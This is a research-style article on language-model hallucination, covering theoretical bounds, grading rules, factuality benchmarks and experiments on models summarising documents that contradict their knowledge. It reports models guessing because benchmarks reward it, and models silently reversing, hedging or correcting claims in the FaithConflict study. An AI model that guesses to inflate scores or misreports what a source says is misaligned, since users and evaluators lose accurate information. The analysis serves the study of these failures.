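With s at 20%, δ at zero and 100 million birthday statements, this comes to about 18%. With one million statements it is only about 8%, so the 20% figure is an approximation for very large datasets. The approximation is good because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about s.

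The theorem assumes that the training data is free of errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that users ask about people as often as the training data mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that answers are random and independent. Error rates can be lower when that assumption fails, because a model can often infer a fact that fits a pattern without having seen it.

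The bound also doesn't explain some notorious errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023) made the original version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where they pointed out that books and articles usually appear many times, in CVs, indexes and other papers. So there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references like those in Deloitte's report. They suggested that limited model capacity might be responsible. They also saw no clear statistical reason for a model to depart from a supplied source, because one can compare the output with the source and discard whatever doesn't match. The bound therefore applies to factuality, and no similar bound is known for faithfulness.

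### Why a model that abstains escapes the bound

All of this applies only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues call such a model calibrated, and they show that pretraining pushes models toward calibration. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training would tend to do it. As a result, a base model, which has been through pretraining only, imitates the training text closely enough for the bound to apply.

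Later training can stop a model from imitating ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a fixed database of questions and a calculator to answer queries such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, which is consistent with the theorem because its output looks nothing like ordinary text and its δ is therefore large. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that, despite their paper's title, their result does not make hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain.

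"Calibrated" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier bridge example, where it meant that a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. A model that declines whenever it is less than 75% sure could be perfectly calibrated in the earlier sense and still have a large δ.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing when they could abstain because of how benchmarks are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

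One model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstain on the other 40. Another might also answer 60 correctly but guess on the other 40, getting 4 right and 36 wrong. The second model would score higher on accuracy, 64% to 60%, despite giving users 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero. A model whose chance of being right is c can then expect

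c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 text says 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain. Under this rule the cautious model in the example keeps its 60 points, while the guesser falls to 64 − 108 = −44.

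Error penalties are an old idea, and some school exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that existing benchmarks should adopt this practice instead of leaving it to specialised hallucination tests. When the penalty is unstated, either a model that often abstains or one that often guesses can look better, depending on the penalty the grader happens to choose. Stating it lets the same model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain more when the penalty is high.

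In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four developers have since released newer models. The researchers compared plain answers with a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy scored higher than plain answers for all four models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The comparison at zero is less informative because the researchers replaced abstention with picking the better of the two answers.

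The same test showed that the models were overconfident. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing. It is weaker evidence that accuracy scores are the reason models still guess, because nobody in the experiment trained anything. To test that, one would train copies of a model against each scoring rule and compare them. Work on training has produced mixed results so far:

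- *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training models to refuse when their confidence is low. Models with only four billion parameters reached confidence calibration comparable to that of frontier models. Among several frontier models, greater accuracy did not go with better calibration. This supports treating the two as separate abilities, though the paper notes that a small model may have an easier job, since it can simply refuse on subjects it knows nothing about.
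- *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) recounts an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues to train models on thresholds stated in the prompt. Their models didn't learn to behave differently at different thresholds. The 2026 paper proposes a new training method to fix this.

Kate Soule, who works on IBM's language models, doubts that better scoring would be enough. In comments reported by IBM Think, she said that a model that always says "I don't know" isn't useful either, and that systems will still need separate checks on whether evidence supports a statement. The proposed rule partly answers her first point, because a model that always abstains scores zero and one with real knowledge can score higher. Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, told IBM Think that the penalty for "I don't know" could also change during pretraining, but that this might damage the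 model in other ways because nobody fully understands why pretraining works so well.

### A proof that language models cannot guarantee truth

In 2023, Bouyamourn used a different argument to prove a broader result, that a language model's most probable output may be false whatever text the model has learned from. For example, two worlds could have exactly the same training text even though the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 in one and in 1938 in the other. A model trained on that text would give the same answer in both worlds, so it would be wrong in at least one.

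According to a companion theorem, training only on true data doesn't solve the problem. A model can produce sentences it has never seen, and these can closely resemble true sentences without meaning the same thing. For example, "The bridge opened in June 1937" is false but differs by only one word from the true sentence, "The bridge opened in May 1937."

Both proofs assume that training never reveals which sentences are true. The model sees only text and would learn the same things whatever the facts were. This is a strong assumption because the proofs vary the facts while holding the text fixed, and in reality the facts influence the text. If the bridge had opened in 1938, the newspapers of May 1937 would not have reported the opening. For a well-documented event, the hypothetical world in which the model is wrong is one where thousands of independent records are wrong too. A historian who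 works only from documents faces much the same limit. Bouyamourn says that his result doesn't mean models always hallucinate. It shows that error is always possible but, unlike the singleton bound, doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

Bouyamourn's definitions put faithfulness before factuality because everything a model has learned about the world reached it through its inputs.

Adding a search engine does not by itself exempt a model from the theorem. A retrieved document becomes part of the prompt, and the training objective does not force the output to agree with it. This is consistent with the errors researchers found in legal research tools that retrieve documents. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar view by considering incentives, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. A model can also miscount letters in text it has been given. When Kalai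 and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

A check applied after the model has written something would escape this limit. Bouyamourn proposes collecting a body of evidence, letting the model generate candidate sentences, printing only those that paraphrase something in the evidence, and replacing the rest with "I don't know". If the paraphrase detector is perfect, the output is faithful to the evidence. But if the evidence were the faulty guidebook, the procedure would block 1937 and print 1927. It would also restrict the model to what someone has collected and verified, which may be far less than the model could otherwise answer correctly. Bouyamourn presents the procedure as a conceptual contribution and does not test it.

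### Conformal factuality

A factuality guarantee is easier to give if it allows some answers to contain errors. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) describe a method that lets the user choose a target, such as 80%, and removes doubtful claims until at least that share of answers contains no error. The method is based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique for putting reliable error bars on any model's output without knowing how the model works.

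The procedure has four steps:

1. Split each answer into separate claims.
2. Score each claim for how likely it is to be true. Their best method has the model write five more answers to the same question and counts how many support the claim.
3. Have people label the claims in a set of example answers as true or false, and use the labels to set a threshold.
4. In new answers, drop the claims that score below the threshold and merge the rest into readable text.

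The guarantee comes from the way the labels set the threshold. Suppose there are nine labelled answers, and we record the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each. Sorted, they are 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.51, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.93. To remove every false claim from an answer, the threshold has to be above its number. For an 80% target with nine examples, the rule is to take the number in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70. Then a new answer about the bridge arrives, with these invented scores:

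| Claim | Score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge is in California | 0.97 | Kept |
| It opened in 1937 | 0.88 | Kept |
| Its towers are 227 metres tall | 0.62 | Dropped, although true |
| Its chief engineer was born in Chicago | 0.41 | Dropped, and false |

The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, whose score is unknown in advance (here it is 0.41). If the new question comes from the same pool as the nine examples, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the threshold removes every false claim. This holds without any assumption about the model, even if the scores are useless, but with bad scores the threshold removes more true claims along with the false ones.

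The number of labelled examples limits how high the target can be. Nine examples can support a target of at most 90%, and a target of 99.9% would require at least 999.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4 with 50 hand-labelled inputs from each of three datasets. For biographies, they raised the share of error-free answers from 25–30% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For questions people typed into Google, they raised it from 78% to 93% by removing roughly a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, they raised it from 75% to as high as 95%, and a 15-point gain required removing only about a tenth of the steps.

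Some of the resulting answers contain very little information. In an answer about one athlete, the system removed everything and recommended a search engine, which counts as correct because it contains no false claim. Someone using the method on clinical notes could meet the target even if it deleted the line saying that a patient had stopped taking her blood thinner.

The 80% is also an average over questions, so it needn't hold for any particular kind of question. If half the questions are about famous people and half are about obscure people, and the answers are correct 98% and 62% of the time respectively, the average is 80%, but a user who asks only about obscure people gets 62%. Mohri and Hashimoto also warn that someone who sets the threshold once, from a small set of examples, may get a rate noticeably different from the target. When they repeatedly split their 50 examples in half,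 setting the threshold on one half and testing on the other, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, though part of that is noise from testing on only 25 answers.

The guarantee no longer holds if the questions change. A threshold set on biographies reflects how GPT-4's scores relate to truth in biographies. If users start asking about drug doses, false claims might routinely score 0.9, and the ranking argument no longer applies because the new questions don't come from the same pool as the examples. Anyone using the guarantee in a safety argument would therefore have to show that the questions in deployment resemble the labelled ones, and keep checking this over time.

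## How models score when the two properties are tested separately

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how often current models err. Proofs about what models can and can't guarantee don't provide these error rates. Factuality and faithfulness need different benchmarks because a test of factuality usually gives the model no source, while a test of faithfulness has to give it one.

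### How the tests work

A closed-book test measures factuality by asking a model short questions without giving it a document or a search tool. The model has to rely on its parametric knowledge, and a grader compares its answer with a reference answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of benchmarks from Google that includes a closed-book test, FACTS Parametric. Its 2,104 questions reflect what people look up, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). The team kept only questions that five openly available models all got wrong. Three people then checked each answer, and the team dropped any question whose answer had no supporting Wikipedia page. Most models have probably trained on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer suggests the model failed to retain or recall a fact it had seen.

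FACTS Grounding measures faithfulness by giving a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to use only that document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each check whether the prompt supports every claim in the response, and fail the response if any claim is unsupported. The judges also fail responses that avoid the request. For example, if a user asks for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a model could reply that wind energy is clean but has some challenges. That reply is faithful to almost any document on the subject, so without the second check, models could get the highest scores by giving vague answers.

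FACTS Multimodal, a benchmark of questions about images in the same suite, treats omissions more strictly. People list the essential facts for each question, and a response scores only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its responses and covered the essential facts in 59.9%. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often, in 68.4% of its responses, but avoided contradictions in only 57.3%.

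Long answers to open questions have no single reference answer to match, so the standard method is to split the answer into separate claims and check each one. If an answer about the Golden Gate Bridge contains 20 claims and the evidence supports 17, its precision is 85%. A widely used version called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) has a language model write Google queries for each claim and then decide whether the results support the claim.

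In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out that SAFE checks claims against only the snippets on the search results page. It may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote that the snippet omits, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by saying less.

### How well judge models agree with people

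Nearly all of these scores come from judge models, so the scores can only be as good as the judges. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges for FACTS Grounding on 320 responses that people had already rated. Their published percentages imply that people found 252 of the responses supported and 68 unsupported, and that the judges did as follows:

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught (of 68) | Supported responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Agreement with people |
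| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (current) | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5 (current) | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (previous) | 10 | 3 | 81% |
| GPT-4o (previous) | 20 | 29 | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (previous) | 19 | 54 | 68% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human judgments most often, although it missed 58 of the 68 bad responses. It passed nearly every response, and most of them were good. A program that passed every response would match human judgments 79% of the time.

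Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported responses, so the rarer kind counts as much as the more common one. Both current judges score about 65 out of 100, compared with 44 for a program that labels every response as supported. They improve on the previous judges, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still misses about half of the unfaithful responses.

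On these 320 responses, the two current judges would together give a grounding score of about 70%, while people would give 79%, so an absolute grounding score could easily be off by several points. Comparisons between models are safer if the judges make the same mistakes on each model's responses, but they might not if, for instance, they are harsher on long responses or unusual wording.

Grading a closed-book answer is easier because the judge only has to compare two short phrases. For FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every answer three times. When Cheng and colleagues added o3 and Grok 4 as judges, the ranking of the tested models stayed the same.

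Fan and colleagues tested judges that check individual claims against cited sources. Two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims from 10 responses about research papers, and agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported the claim. Fan's judge, which reads full texts and PDFs, matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, and SAFE matched it 81.8% of the time. The two judges differ by about seven claims, which is weak evidence that one is better. These are raw agreement rates, which can look good for the same reason that Gemini 1.5 Pro's did.

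For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and graded the answers from personal knowledge. Frontier judge models identified the known errors with an F1 of 0.93, much higher than the FACTS judges' 0.46 and 0.50 for finding unsupported responses. Checking a handful of facts about one man is probably much easier than checking a long response against a long document, so a judge's score on one task is weak evidence of how well it would do on the other.

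### Closed-book knowledge and grounding in the FACTS results

Cheng and colleagues scored 15 models in December 2025. These seven show how far the two properties can come apart:

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Declined to answer (closed-book) | Grounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 1.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 69.6% |
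| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 5.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 14.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 58.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed-book accuracy but 5 points lower on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer than half as many closed-book questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro but did about as well on grounding. OpenAI's o3 had the fourth-best closed-book score and the second-worst grounding score.

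Across all 15 models, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.33, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few models, this estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. It is also sensitive to individual models. Leaving out o3 raises it to 0.48, and leaving out o4-mini lowers it to 0.21. Models from the same company also share data and methods, so there are effectively fewer than 15 independent cases. I would put more weight on the individual contrasts, some of which are far larger than the margins of error of two or three points.

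Abstention explains part of the pattern. GPT-5 mini has one of the lowest closed-book scores because it declined about two-thirds of the questions. It got 49.6% of its attempted questions right, compared with 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If we measure closed-book accuracy only on attempted questions, its correlation with grounding rises to 0.45. But abstention can't explain the change between the two Gemini Pro models, since both answered more than 98% of the closed-book questions.

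A change of judges can't easily explain it either. The December 2025 version introduced stricter judges, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones, but both Gemini models appear in the new results. The judging could still be biased, because models tend to favour their own outputs and one of the judges belongs to the same generation as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using a second judge from OpenAI reduces this problem but may not remove it.

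Response length could matter more. Because one unsupported claim fails a whole response, a model that writes more has more chances to fail. Suppose each claim from either model has an independent 98% chance of being right. If one model makes 15 claims per response and the other makes 20, their responses will pass about 74% and 67% of the time, which is close to the actual gap between the two Gemini models. The score also falls when a model avoids the request. Gemini 3 Pro scored worse on this test, but the score alone doesn't establish that a larger share of its claims misreport the documents.

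Models from different companies later led the two tests. In March, the Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first on grounding, with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on closed-book questions, with 78.9%.

### AA-Omniscience and the cost of a wrong answer

FACTS Parametric ranks models by accuracy, which rewards guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers. It has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A GPT-5 agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. For example, one question requires the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

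A grading model then counts the answers that are correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*) and incorrect (*i*), and the questions on which the model abstained (*a*). "25" would be partially correct for the coal question because the exact figure is 24.8. The benchmark reports accuracy along with two other numbers:

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

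The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer, when it could have given a partial answer or declined. Here is how the formulas treat two invented models on 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesser | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Cautious model | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 9% |

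The guesser is more accurate, but it gives users eight times as many false answers. The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers falsely when it lacks the right answer, not the share of its answers that are false. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones would have a rate of 100%, although it makes no more false statements than the cautious model. Users also need to know how often a model lacks the right answer.

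The net score deducts one point for a wrong answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, that penalty makes answering worthwhile whenever a model's confidence is above 50%. However, the AA-Omniscience instructions don't state the penalty, so a model can't adjust its caution to match. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in the original test because only three models scored above zero.

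In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

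Because the three measures share the same counts, one can work out figures that the page's headlines omit:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than any other model on the list, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly.

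Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon scores 59. They tie at a penalty of roughly half a point, and at three points Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. This calculation assumes that each model would give the same answers whatever the penalty, but they might answer differently if the question stated it.

The company keeps some questions private because developers could train on any it publishes. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. If many developers had trained on the public questions, we would expect the public scores to be higher than the private ones. The benchmark is also limited because its questions are all in English and draw heavily on American and British sources. GPT-5 wrote the questions,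 which may favour models with similar phrasing.

### Long conversations with citations

People often ask chatbots follow-up questions and get detailed answers, so short questions are a poor match for this kind of use. HalluHard tests it with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The prompts include an instruction for the model being tested to cite a source for its factual claims.

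Outside programming, the judge checks whether the cited reference exists and whether it supports the claim, and a claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The first check tests factuality, and the second tests faithfulness to a source that the model itself chose. In one failed claim, a model said that the paper behind a benchmark called SimpleQA gathers questions on time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it stresses that the answers should not change over time.

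A true claim also fails if the model attributes it to a paper that doesn't contain it. The error rate on this test is therefore closer to a measure of how often readers who follow a citation won't find the claim there. A rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the claims are false.

Outside programming, Fan and colleagues ran each model on 100 opening questions per subject and checked up to five claims from each answer. On programming they used all 200 questions, and the judge marked a whole response as a hallucination if anything in its installation commands, imports or function calls did not exist. On research questions, web search made a large difference:

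| Model | Reference errors | Content errors | Content errors among claims with a sound reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 24% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 66% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 49% |

I calculated the last column from the overall error rates, leaving out claims whose reference had already failed. Search nearly eliminated invented references for both models. It did much less to make them report real papers correctly, especially for GPT-5.2, which still misattributed about half of its claims with a sound reference. Part of the difference between the models may come from what they cite. Claude cited more encyclopedia-like pages, while GPT cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search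 results.

Averaged over all four subjects, search cut Opus 4.5's error rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2's from 53.8% to 38.2%. But Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search on programming, as did GPT-5.2 on legal cases.

Error rates rose as conversations went on in subjects that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. Error rates fell on programming questions, probably because users' requests tend to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

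Letting a model reason before answering reduced errors in some cases. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 28.8% with a little reasoning. The rate then rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell to 25.7% at high effort. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more opportunities for error.

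According to HalluHard, checking a fixed number of claims per answer stops models from raising their scores by saying less. I think this is only partly right. A fixed number prevents long answers from dominating the average, but a model that made five safe claims and omitted everything difficult would still score very well.

Fan and colleagues also ran a short closed-book experiment with 350 questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and some about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the work was invented and made more errors when it was real. The researchers suggest that an obscure work leaves some traces in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right. If so, asking a chatbot about a paper that doesn't exist is a poor check on its reliability, because invented works are the easier case.

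### Is factuality just ability under another name?

A factuality benchmark may only measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) raised this objection to safety benchmarks in general, arguing that many track general capability so closely that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

Some of the evidence supports the objection, in that accuracy from memory does look like a form of ability. In HalluHard, the average error rate without search falls from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. It also falls from Claude's small model to its medium and large ones. Jackson and colleagues found that among models whose size is public, larger ones were clearly more accurate on closed-book questions.

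Jackson and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%. Two other models, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, did well on the company's index of general capability but had poor net scores because they guessed so often.

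However, a low hallucination rate can be very easy to achieve. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can reach that figure by declining to answer almost every question, which requires no understanding of its own limits.

A better test is whether a model declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong. A model that abstained at random would give fewer answers, but the same share of them would be right. Counting only answers that were either fully right or wrong, Fable 5.1 got about 76% right and Carbon got about 93%. Carbon's accuracy over all the questions is lower than Fable 5.1's, so Carbon was most likely better at picking which questions to answer.

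I think it's reasonable to call this selectivity an ability too, but accuracy doesn't measure it, and the more accurate of these two models showed less of it. Fable 5.1 may also answer even when it can tell that it is likely to be wrong, but scores like these can't show whether it does. So although the objection is mostly right about how much a model knows, it is mostly wrong about what a model does when it doesn't know.

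The company's capability index now includes the benchmark, so future comparisons between the two will have some correlation built in. Sebastian Raschka reports that version 5.0 of the index gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucination. The earlier comparison, from 2025, used an index made up of ten other tests.

The FACTS Grounding scores suggest that faithfulness doesn't simply improve with ability either. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a reference world that the researchers control. On its hardest tasks, o3 had an error rate of 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for the much newer GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. These gaps are too small to rank the models, but they show no clear gain from newer models. o3 did very badly on FACTS Grounding, however, so a model's rank on one test of this kind may not carry over to another.

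### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. The factuality figures in these cards can look far better than the ones above. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate as low as about 1% without web browsing on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers. On HalluHard, GPT-5 had an error rate of 71.8% without search.

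Both figures can be correct. LongFact covers well-documented topics, while HalluHard tests niche details and counts a claim as wrong if the cited source doesn't support it. The 1% figure alone could mislead someone doing legal or medical research into thinking the problem was nearly solved.

Some tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate good models from each other. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, so a perfect model would score around 97%.

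Published figures can also change after release. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had altered several of GPT-6 Astra's benchmark results within about a day of announcing the model. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, changed how it grades several tests, including AA-Omniscience, and said that more robust grading had raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Small differences between models' scores can therefore come from the date of the test rather than from the models.

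## What models do when a source contradicts what they know

Grounding benchmarks mostly use ordinary documents, which rarely contradict what a model has learned. They therefore reveal little about what happens when the model has learned the right answer and the document gives a wrong one. To test this, a researcher can write two versions of a document that differ only in whether the central claim is true, and ask a model to summarise each. If the model reports the true claim but changes the false one, its knowledge has probably influenced the summary.

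### Experiments with swapped answers

The earliest experiments of this kind used short factual questions. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name. One question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the altered passage states that the country declared war on Taiwan. The model still answered "Germany". Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

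memorization ratio = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

where *p*ₒ is how often the model gives the original answer after the swap, and *p*ₛ is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio ignores answers that match neither.

For questions like those in the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. However, much of this was recall of a particular training set. One model's ratio was 29.5% on its training questions but only 1.5% on questions whose answers it had never seen in training. When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, so a model can learn to follow the passage.

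Later results seemed to conflict. Xie and others found in 2023 that models often change their answers when the contrary evidence is convincing, according to *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an experiment in which models given evidence on both sides tended to keep the answer they already had.

Sun and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on the task. They asked six models each question in several wordings and kept only the answers that a model gave consistently. They then gave that model passages that agreed with or contradicted those answers. When a model only had to copy a sentence, a contradiction made little difference. When it had to answer a question using only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its earlier answer. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage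 contained an implausible contradiction than when the passage agreed with its answer.

### FaithConflict

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole documents. Its dataset, FaithConflict, has 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words per document. Each document presents its claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. One document in each pair makes a claim the model should accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden infant death. The other makes a claim the model should reject, such as that infants should sleep on their stomachs "for the deepest and safest sleep".

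The basic prompt asks for a one-sentence summary. A judge model then compares the summary with the document and assigns one of eight labels. I've written an example of each for the document about stomach sleeping:

| Label | Example summary | Counts as faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful report | "A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | Yes |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Yes |
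| Hedging | "A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
| Editorial labelling | "A study falsely concluded that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. However, they should sleep on their backs." | No |
| Reframing | "This fictional study imagines that stomach sleeping is safest." | No |
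| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | No |
| Silent reversal | "A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs." | No |

The faithfulness gap measures how much the model's agreement with the claim matters:

gap = % faithful when the claim is acceptable − % faithful when it is not

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 99.0% of the acceptable claims faithfully and 66.7% of the others, a gap of 32.3 percentage points.

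Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from eight model families. With the basic prompt, every checkpoint had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. A version of Tulu-3 8B trained without explicit safety data had the smallest gap. It faithfully reported only the acceptable claim in 70 pairs and only the unacceptable claim in 35, so even this gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

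The gaps grew with size in the finished versions of all five open families. In Llama 3.1, the gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion weights and 26.1 at 70 billion. The increase was much smaller in Gemma-3, from 10.7 to 13.5 points. Size doesn't explain the differences between families, since the finished Tulu-3 8B had a gap of 23.2 points and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, had one of 15.8.

The gap also varied by topic. It averaged 30.7 points on safety topics (health and science misinformation and stereotypes), 16.8 on mathematics and settled facts, and −0.4 on contested questions. The contested questions served as controls, because a model with no firm view on a claim should have no reason to change it. The result supports the idea that the gap comes from disagreement, but the controls are imperfect. One of the contested historical claims is that the Armenian genocide is "exaggerated for political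 purposes", which most models would presumably reject.

### Visible and silent failures

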